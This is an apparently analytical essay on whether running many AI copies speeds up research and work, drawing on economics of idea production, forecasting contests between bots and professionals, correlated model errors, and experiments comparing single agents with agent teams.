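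Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. People who left research for other work had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work were less able than the average researcher. The spread of earnings also widened as more people went to college. The 49% comes from a model fitted to these patterns, so it assumes that pay reflects ability. Their supplement, updated in July 2026, adds more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young Americans that began in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the newer inventors may have had less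 experience.

Bloom and colleagues thought they had already allowed for weaker recruits, because a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to research spending. Ekerdt and Wu reply that dividing spending by average pay undoes the correction. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each and adds 100 who are half as able at $50,000 each. It spends $15 million, and average pay is $75,000. Dividing spending by average pay gives 200 researchers, but their combined ability equals that of only 150 of the original researchers.

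This loss differs from both duplication and the depletion of easy ideas. It grows with the share of the workforce that does research, which rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and stops when that share stops rising. Separating it from the permanent losses raises the long-run economic growth predicted by standard models by a factor of 1.85. But counting researchers without accounting for their ability will make some of this loss look like a low λ.

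Adding copies of one model doesn't dilute quality as hiring more people can, so a λ estimated from counts of people is probably too low for copies on that account. But copies may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would make the estimate too high. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The easy ideas have already been found, and adding AI copies does not change that. A thousand new copies raise S in the equation, but they face the same A and β as the researchers they join. Training time may be a partial exception. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors now get their first patent at a later age, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. Some of what economists measure as β could reflect this extra learning, which new copies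 would not have to repeat.

### Small and large teams

The equation counts every researcher equally, whether they work alone or in a group of fifty. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, studied how the size of a team affects the kind of work it does. Their sample was more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption score that depends on what later authors cite. If later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, the score treats the paper as having replaced that work. If they cite both, it treats the paper as a development of the older work. The formula is

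$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

where n_i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, n_j the number that cite both it and its references, and n_k the number that cite only its references. A paper with 60, 20 and 20 of these scores 0.4. The maximum is 1 and the minimum −1.

As team size rose from one to fifty, the average paper dropped 70 percentiles in the ranking by disruption, the average patent 30 and the average software project 50. Most of the drop appeared even when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so weaker members are unlikely to be the main cause. If the pattern reflects how large groups settle on ideas, a large team of equally able AI copies could show it too. But the pattern may also arise because people choose teams to suit their projects. For example, a physicist who wants to test an established theory with an expensive instrument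 needs many colleagues, and the resulting paper will build on earlier work.

Critics have objected to the score itself. The more references a paper lists, the more likely it is that a later author will cite at least one of them, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its content. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, reanalysed the relationship with this in mind and found that team size had a very small effect, which turned positive for teams of about eight or more. Missing data can also raise the score, since a paper whose references are absent from the database can appear perfectly disruptive. A low score also doesn't mean that a paper has little value. One of the first experiments to produce a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, contributed to a Nobel Prize, but its score still classes it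 as developing earlier work.

The evidence that large teams do less original work is therefore weak. Even if it were strong, it would tell us more about how to organise AI copies than about how many to run, because someone with a thousand copies can divide them into two hundred teams of five.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the 2020 finding more directly. Fort and colleagues followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their labour productivity faster, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. If that is right, the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues attributed to research started elsewhere in the economy.

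Counting ideas by patents is the weak point, since firms can file more patents for legal or competitive reasons. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence that patents have not become worthless. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), avoids the problem because it uses manufacturers' productivity between 1976 and 2018. It finds that the return on research spending rose sharply, but also that the results became obsolete faster and technological rivalry between firms increased. An idea that lets one firm overtake another can be very profitable for that firm while adding much less to the economy. Rival firms that all bought more AI copies could lose part of the benefit in the same way.

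Both papers cast doubt on the estimate that β is more than 3 for the whole economy, but neither gives a reason to dismiss the figures for chips, where progress is measured by counting transistors and research effort still rose 18-fold. A forecast for AI copies is very sensitive to β. If λ = 1, a workforce a hundred times as large would raise technology to about 4.6 times its old level before growth fell back to its old rate with β = 3, and to a hundred times its old level with β = 1.

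## Forecasting by ten bots and ten professionals

A forecaster gives a probability for an event, such as a 70% chance that a company will apply to list its shares by March, and the outcome then shows how accurate the forecast was. People and AI systems can answer the same questions under the same scoring rule, which allows a direct comparison between them.

### What improved human forecasts

The best evidence about people comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research office. The project's pooled forecasts beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015).

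Some of that came from selection. After the first year, the project picked the best 2% of its 2,800 volunteers and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, so their scores were mostly not luck. Working in teams also helped. Volunteers in online teams were on average 23% more accurate than those who worked alone, and superforecasters became about 50% more accurate when they were teamed together in the second year. These gains can't be added together because they overlap. For example, the superforecasters already had a year's practice when they joined those teams.

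The project averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. It made this last adjustment because if ten people each say 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. The adjustment helped large groups of ordinary volunteers a lot and the superforecaster teams much less, because team members had already told one another what they knew. It would be a mistake with ten AI copies that had read the same briefing, because they would all be relying on the same information.

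Robin Hogarth calculated in *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978) that, under a wide range of conditions, a group of 8 to 12 experts predicts nearly as well as any larger group.

### The contest

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run contests between professional forecasters and bots since 2024. Each bot is a program that gathers news, passes it to one or more language models and submits a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question from May to August.

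*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's analysis of the previous round, explains the method. The two teams had 99 questions in common that spring, on subjects such as the price of petrol and the number of cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on these 99. It combined each team's forecasts in the same way, taking the median probability for yes-or-no questions and averaging the forecasts for numerical ones. But the professionals had three days and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

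If b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and p is the professionals' probability, the bots' score on a question is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{b}{p}$$

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lower it sharply. For example, a team that gave 1% to something that happened, when its opponents gave 10%, loses 230 points on that question. The last column of the table illustrates each average score with a single question on which the professionals gave 70% to the true outcome.

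| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap between the teams is not statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, because a hundred or so questions are too few to detect a small difference. The spring results were compatible with anything from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every bot.

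The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells human forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which disappeared in the 2026 rounds. It also objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. That objection still holds, because a tie on this spring's petrol prices is weak evidence that bots would match professionals in forecasting the next decade of Chinese politics.

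### Ten bots are not ten copies

The bot team had ten members both when it lost by 20 points and when it almost drew level, so it improved because of better models and better software around them, not extra bots. The contest shows that a small group of AI forecasters can do about as well as a small group of very good people, but it provides little evidence about what a hundred copies would add.

Metaculus also tested teams of different sizes. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with the highest estimate for a team of four. Beyond ten, scores fell until they levelled off at around fifty bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Scores fell in the large teams because each enlargement added bots with worse records. Adding copies of the best bot would avoid this dilution of quality.

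The ten bots differ in how they search for news, what instructions they give the models and how they combine the answers, but they also have much in common. Of the ten best-placed entrants who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for at least part of the final forecast. Many bots are also already small teams of copies. For example, the standard bots that Metaculus runs for comparison ask the same model the same question five times and combine the answers.

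### Why pooling saturates

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the errors of each of n forecasters have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 one forecaster's error tells you nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 they all make the same errors. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

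The first term in the brackets adds up the n individual variances, and the second adds up the covariances between forecasters. With m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Limit |
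|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of the serial fraction. It also explains why Hogarth's 8 to 12 experts were enough. At a correlation of 0.3, ten people supply four-fifths of what an infinite number could.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and notes that it assumes all forecasters' errors have equal variance. The formula also leaves out any bias that the whole group shares. If every forecaster puts the chance of "yes" ten points too high, their average will also be ten points too high.

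*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested copies directly by averaging the forecasts from ten separate runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), fell from 0.152 for one run to 0.142 for ten, an improvement of 6.6%. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the random variation between them, so that variation must account for about 0.011 of the original score. The other 0.141 is common to all the runs. A million copies would therefore lower the score only from 0.142 to 0.141.

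Much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. A perfect forecaster who gives 70% to events that have a 70% chance of happening still averages a Brier score of 0.21 on them, because nobody can know which 30% will fail to happen. Adding analysts, whether human or AI, can't remove that part of the error.

Averaging ten runs made the forecasts much more consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and averaging cut the squared discrepancy by 76%. But adjusting the forecasts on related questions to be consistent with one another improved accuracy more than the tenfold increase in runs did.

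### How alike the errors are

Copies of one model are the extreme case of correlated errors, but combining forecasts from competing companies' models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of equally similar models would be equivalent to more than 1.3.

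Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent forecasters. The contrast is probably exaggerated because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts every surprise as a shared mistake. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even though neither has made a mistake. Human forecasters would share surprises too, so a fair comparison would measure both groups' errors on the same questions.

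Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which have settled answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time in one collection of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Tempting wrong options attract people too, so some agreement above chance is not unique to models.

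Errors were more alike when two models came from the same company. They were also more alike when both models were more accurate, even if the models came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder to assemble a diverse team from the best models on the market.

Later studies applied the formula to panels of models that label or check data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on about 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with 21 combinations of models and instructions, which were together worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between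 judges from different families. If those figures held for larger panels, a panel from one family could be worth at most 1.9 independent judges, and a panel with every model from a different family at most 2.9.

Human teams have this problem too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 models that research groups submitted to a US forecasting hub. Pooling 28 of them improved on a simple baseline by 34%, but the gain could have been far larger if their errors had been independent and unbiased. Fourteen of the models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.86. Epidemiologists who fit similar equations to the same case counts are somewhat like AI copies, because their errors are likely to be correlated.

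### Mixed teams

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) compares identical agents with mixed ones on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge problems. Accuracy rose with the first few identical agents, but adding more barely improved it. Two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

Their explanation is based on the number of "effective channels", lines of reasoning that don't repeat one another. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. Each new channel finds, on average, a fraction α of the relevant information still missing, so K channels leave (1−α)^K of all the relevant information undiscovered. If α is 40%, one channel finds 40% of the information, two find 64% and three find 78%. Returns diminish even in a perfectly varied team, because later members have less left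 to find. A team of identical agents stops improving much earlier, because extra copies add no new channels.

The experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and some kinds of variety had modest effects. In one test, the agents played different personas while the mix of underlying models stayed the same. When sixteen agents voted on school mathematics problems, the varied personas raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 126 questions, so the improvement would be three questions. When two agents debated the same problems, accuracy was slightly lower with varied personas.

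### Making copies differ on purpose

One could reply to these results that similarity is a choice, because a model's owner can give each copy different instructions, evidence or extra training, and can add other companies' models to the team.

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by the variance of 0.01. Averaging two copies that both said 70% would gain nothing. Instructing a copy to "think like a contrarian" therefore helps the team only if it increases the variance by more than it increases the average squared error.

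Changing the instructions seems to be the weakest way to make agents differ. *SynthAVE* found that an additional prompt added little compared with an additional model family, which fits the small effect of personas in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Giving each agent different evidence looks more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that such agents revised their views substantially in discussion, avoided herding and did better than agents with identical evidence. In another study it covers, discussion improved the accuracy of groups that mixed several models but not of groups built from one. Members of the superforecaster teams similarly had information to share with one another.

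The most relevant test comes from Mantic, a company whose bot was on Metaculus's spring team. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest and searched for the best combination of five forecasts per question. The best one used two forecasts from an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, yet leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

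The specially trained model is the best evidence that deliberate variety can improve forecasts. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7. Some of that gain may come from the trained model's own accuracy rather than its difference from the others. The study also chose the best of 101 combinations using the same 113 questions it scored them on, which inflates the winner's score, and it reports no margins of error. It allowed at most three forecasts from each model, so it could not have found that five from one model were best.

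A buyer can run any number of copies of Grok 4, and each costs as little as the first. But to keep improving its forecasts after the first few copies, it needs another model that is about as accurate and makes different mistakes. Few companies make models that good, and training a new variant costs far more than starting another copy. A hundredth independent opinion could therefore cost much more than a hundredth copy, if anyone can produce it at all.

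## Controlled tests of single agents against agent teams

The forecasting bots worked separately, and a formula combined their answers. In work that takes many steps, agents can also divide the task, discuss it and interfere with one another. To test whether a team is worth using, an experimenter has to give one agent and a team the same tasks, model, tools and instructions. The total token limit should also be the same, which is harder to arrange. If five agents beat one after using five times as many tokens, the extra tokens may explain the result.

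### Five ways to organise the same model

The largest experiment of this kind comes from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures:

- A single agent does the whole task and can look back at everything it has done.
- In an independent team, several agents attempt the task without communicating. A final step joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
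- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the task, hands out the parts and checks what comes back. The other agents communicate only with the lead.
- In a decentralised team, every agent debates with every other until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five structures on four benchmarks. They then ran eight of the models on two more benchmarks, because Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth. That makes 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The table shows the average success of single agents on five of the benchmarks, and how far above or below it three kinds of team scored.

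| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: a junior analyst's research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| WorkBench: office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| PlanCraft: crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

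The changes are relative, so +81% on Finance Agent means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Hybrid teams had the smallest loss on PlanCraft, at 39%. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time. Independent teams did 2% better and centralised teams 19% worse. Across all the results, teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%), but that figure combines large gains and losses.

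The logs show that financial research gained so much because a lead agent could give regulatory news to one agent, company filings to a second and the effects on operations to a third, and then combine their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and examined none of them in depth.

Making a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the grid, and craft. Centralised teams split this among three agents, but only one did anything necessary. Of the other two, one had to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and one had to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

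Amdahl's law predicts that extra workers won't help with a sequential task, but not that they will do harm, as they did here. The harm arose because the agents shared a limited budget, spent part of it on messages, and knew one another's work only through those messages. A human manager with too many staff for a job could leave most of them idle, but the experiment fixed each team's structure in advance, so its teams could not shrink to one agent when that would have been best.

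It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues allowed each team member fewer steps than a single agent and report matching total tokens at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Their efficiency figures don't fit this. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from using more tokens.

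The number of reasoning turns also grew faster than team size. Going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns, according to the paper's fitted formula. The paper infers that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. The results for larger teams, with up to nine agents, are less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

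### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs how much extra work resulted when agents' mistakes spread. Relative to a single agent, this "error amplification" was 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised, 5.1 in hybrid and 4.4 in centralised ones. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the analysis included the other measures of coordination, error amplification helped to predict success only in combination with the single agent's success rate.

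Single agents overlooked something they had already established in about 16 to 25% of cases. Independent teams were no better, at 24%, but the rate was only 8% in centralised teams because the lead agent could notice what was missing. Hybrid teams misread messages or clashed over assignments in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

The independent team is a poor test of running many copies separately because its agents' answers were never compared, like the overlapping reports that intelligence agencies sent to officials. Even a simple check, such as taking the median, as Metaculus did with its bots' forecasts, would probably have removed some of the errors. The 70% loss on PlanCraft therefore reflects how the team combined its answers as well as the lack of communication.

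### The 45% rule

The best-known result of the experiment is a threshold. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where P is the single agent's success on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, additional agents lower the team's performance. This is plausible, because a team whose members usually fail alone has many tasks to rescue, while a team whose members usually succeed has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

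The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and already included the 45% threshold. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were added later, so the rule could be tested on tasks that had not been used to derive it. The rule was right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark. The additions also weakened some other results. On the first four benchmarks, heavy coordination was clearly more harmful when a task involved many tools, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant across all six. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

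Even that may be generous, because the estimate of 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which makes the crossing point very uncertain. The results also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the analysis allowed for this, tasks that are easy for one agent were still easy for teams, but the effect that produces the threshold, in which extra agents become less useful as the single agent gets better, was no longer significant. A related effect remained, with the spread of errors doing more damage where single agents were already good.

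Some of the averages don't fit the rule either. Single agents scored well above 45% on WorkBench, yet decentralised teams improved on them. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored below 45%, but centralised teams did much worse than they did. PlanCraft's tasks are sequential and its single-agent score is above the threshold, so we can't tell which of the two explains the teams' losses there. The check on the two new benchmarks used only 20 tasks from each, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each configuration's success rate.

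The fitted equation is better at choosing a structure than at predicting a success rate. It picked the best of the five structures in 87% of configurations that had not been used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the most capable models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models succeed alone on many more of these tasks, so by this rule they should need teams less often, at least until people give them harder work.

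### Assigning work in advance

Kim and colleagues measured how often teams succeeded. Mieczkowski and colleagues instead timed programming teams and found smaller speed-ups on jobs with more dependent steps, which fits the contrast between financial research and crafting. Their teams were also faster when subtasks were assigned than when agents chose their own, and the two arrangements failed in different ways.

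Confusion caused most of the failures in teams that chose their own subtasks. The median team failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams that were assigned their subtasks. Agents overwrote one another's files and sometimes started on a function before a teammate had written the functions it depended on. These teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens and talked but completed nothing. Larger teams used more tokens without finishing any faster.

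Teams with assigned work were more exposed to delay, because the other agents could not take over a slow agent's subtask and might have to wait for it. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.6 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up unfinished work. In teams with assigned work, the gap was longer on jobs with a chain of dependent steps. Assigning the work in advance was still the better choice, because delays of a few seconds did much less harm than the confusion in teams without assigned work.

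The teams did not have to work for that advantage, because the experimenters did the planning and knew every subtask and dependency before the agents started. A lead agent on a real project must first use tokens to discover the dependencies. If it gets them wrong, it may assign work that cannot yet begin, much as the centralised teams invented subtasks in PlanCraft.

### Current models on whole applications

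In October 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, first as a single agent and then as a team. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the application to as many as five others at once. Other agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests the applications passed. Vals AI also varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons as it works.

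| Model and effort | Score, single → team | Cost per application | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the first gain, of 7.3 points, is statistically significant, and it would remain so after a correction for making four comparisons. The other results don't rule out a benefit from teams. For Opus at maximum effort, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Vals AI ran each set-up only once.

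For Sol at medium effort, the team cost about 25 cents more for each point it gained. For Opus at maximum effort, it cost about $29 more per point, if the gain was real at all. Most of the extra money paid for rereading. Stored text is cheap enough that briefing a copy once is nearly free, but each agent keeps its own copy of the specification and of its work so far, and the system sends all of it to the model again at every step. The agents under Opus's lead read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million.

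All four single agents were far above Kim and colleagues' threshold, so the rule correctly predicts every result except Sol's gain at medium effort. But the rule applies to equal budgets, and Sol's team spent two and a half times as much as the single agent. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored higher than that team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. One Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than either Sol team and cost $4.08.

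Vals AI gave both models the same short instruction, but they also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead split up the application within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote a specification of how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. This extra coordination may be why Opus's teams were slower than its single agents. Comparing the two models' teams therefore also means comparing how each model managed its team.

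### Teams that share discoveries

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found much larger gains with a different design. Their teams had no lead, and every agent pursued the whole goal rather than an assigned part. The agents could read a shared log of results, failures and scores. Each had to claim an approach that no other agent was trying. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and still had to keep one variation of its own. These rules discourage the duplication that seems likely among identical copies.

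Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games whose rules the player has to work out. A single agent completed fewer than 1% of the games. The best of five separate agents completed 2.2%, while a team of five completed 8.0%, about as many as the best of 33 separate agents. A single agent failed one game, LP85, in all 64 attempts, but teams of five completed it in 65% of trials. Extra attempts alone can hardly explain this difference, because even if a single agent's true chance of success were 4.6%, the highest reasonably compatible with 64 failures, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

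Going from three agents to five raised the share of completed games from 4.6% to 8.0%, slightly more than in proportion to the number of agents. But output tripled, from about 8 million tokens to 24 million, so returns per token fell. The gains were also concentrated in a few games, since teams of five never completed 21 of the 25.

Park and colleagues then varied the budget on LP85 and another game. A single agent with five times the usual allowance of moves never cleared more than 10% of trials at any level of LP85, so the team's advantage did not come just from having more moves. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual allowance, the team did worse than a single agent because none of the five had enough moves to discover anything worth sharing. Kim and colleagues' teams also had to divide a budget, which may partly explain why the two sets of results differ.

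In one packing puzzle, identical copies of an agent contributed different things. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most others, but its program was too slow to help. A second agent wrote a fast version from the first one's message, without reading its code. A third then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The resulting program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents that had used the same total time as the 20 teams.

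The games and the packing program both gave the agents a score that tracked their progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where such feedback is less reliable, a team of two did better than one attempt but no better than two separate attempts. An agent that cannot tell which of two partial solutions is better can as easily switch to the worse one as to the better one.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment from Microsoft Research, tested far larger teams without a lead agent. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce five large programs that they could run but not read. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests, a team of eight passed 20.7%, a team of 32 passed 26.5% and a team of 128 passed 28.8%. On one program, a team of 1,024 passed 55.1% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 33.9% for one.

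Teams can thus keep improving far beyond the three or four agents that Kim and colleagues thought a fixed budget could support, but here the budget grew because every added agent brought its own tokens. Returns diminished steeply, with 128 times as many agents passing about one and a half times as many tests. A single agent with more than six hours might also have caught up with some of the teams, so these results mainly show what large teams can do before a deadline.

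### Better models or better organisation?

One explanation for these results is that better models benefit less from working in teams. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the advantage of teams on complex tasks narrowed as models improved, using models such as GPT-4o that are now very old. The 45% rule, the results for Opus and the results on ARC-AGI-3 all fit this explanation. Park and colleagues deliberately used an older model on ARC-AGI-3 because newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, now succeed easily on it, so replacing the model improved performance far more than adding four agents.

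Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, argue instead that the problem is poor management. Drawing on research about human organisations, they tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. They say agents in a simple system settle into one line of reasoning, an "idea basin", and stay there. The phased organisation first explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. In another test, they arranged the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement, which depended on the task, gained up to 13 percentage points.

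These percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 problems. A difference of five problems between the independent agents and the team of four could be luck, but a difference of ten is less likely to be. The percentages alone don't show how much of that difference comes from better organisation and how much from using more tokens. Exploring several approaches and sending each promising answer to a team of checkers is likely to take more tokens than a simple attempt. If the phased organisation used several times as many, a fair comparison would give the independent agents proportionally more attempts.

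The older experiments provide better evidence that organisation matters. On BrowseComp-Plus, with the same models and tasks, teams ranged from 35% worse than a single agent to 9% better, depending on their structure. Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams went from slower than one agent to faster when somebody else assigned the work. The experimenters got both results without using a better model or more agents.

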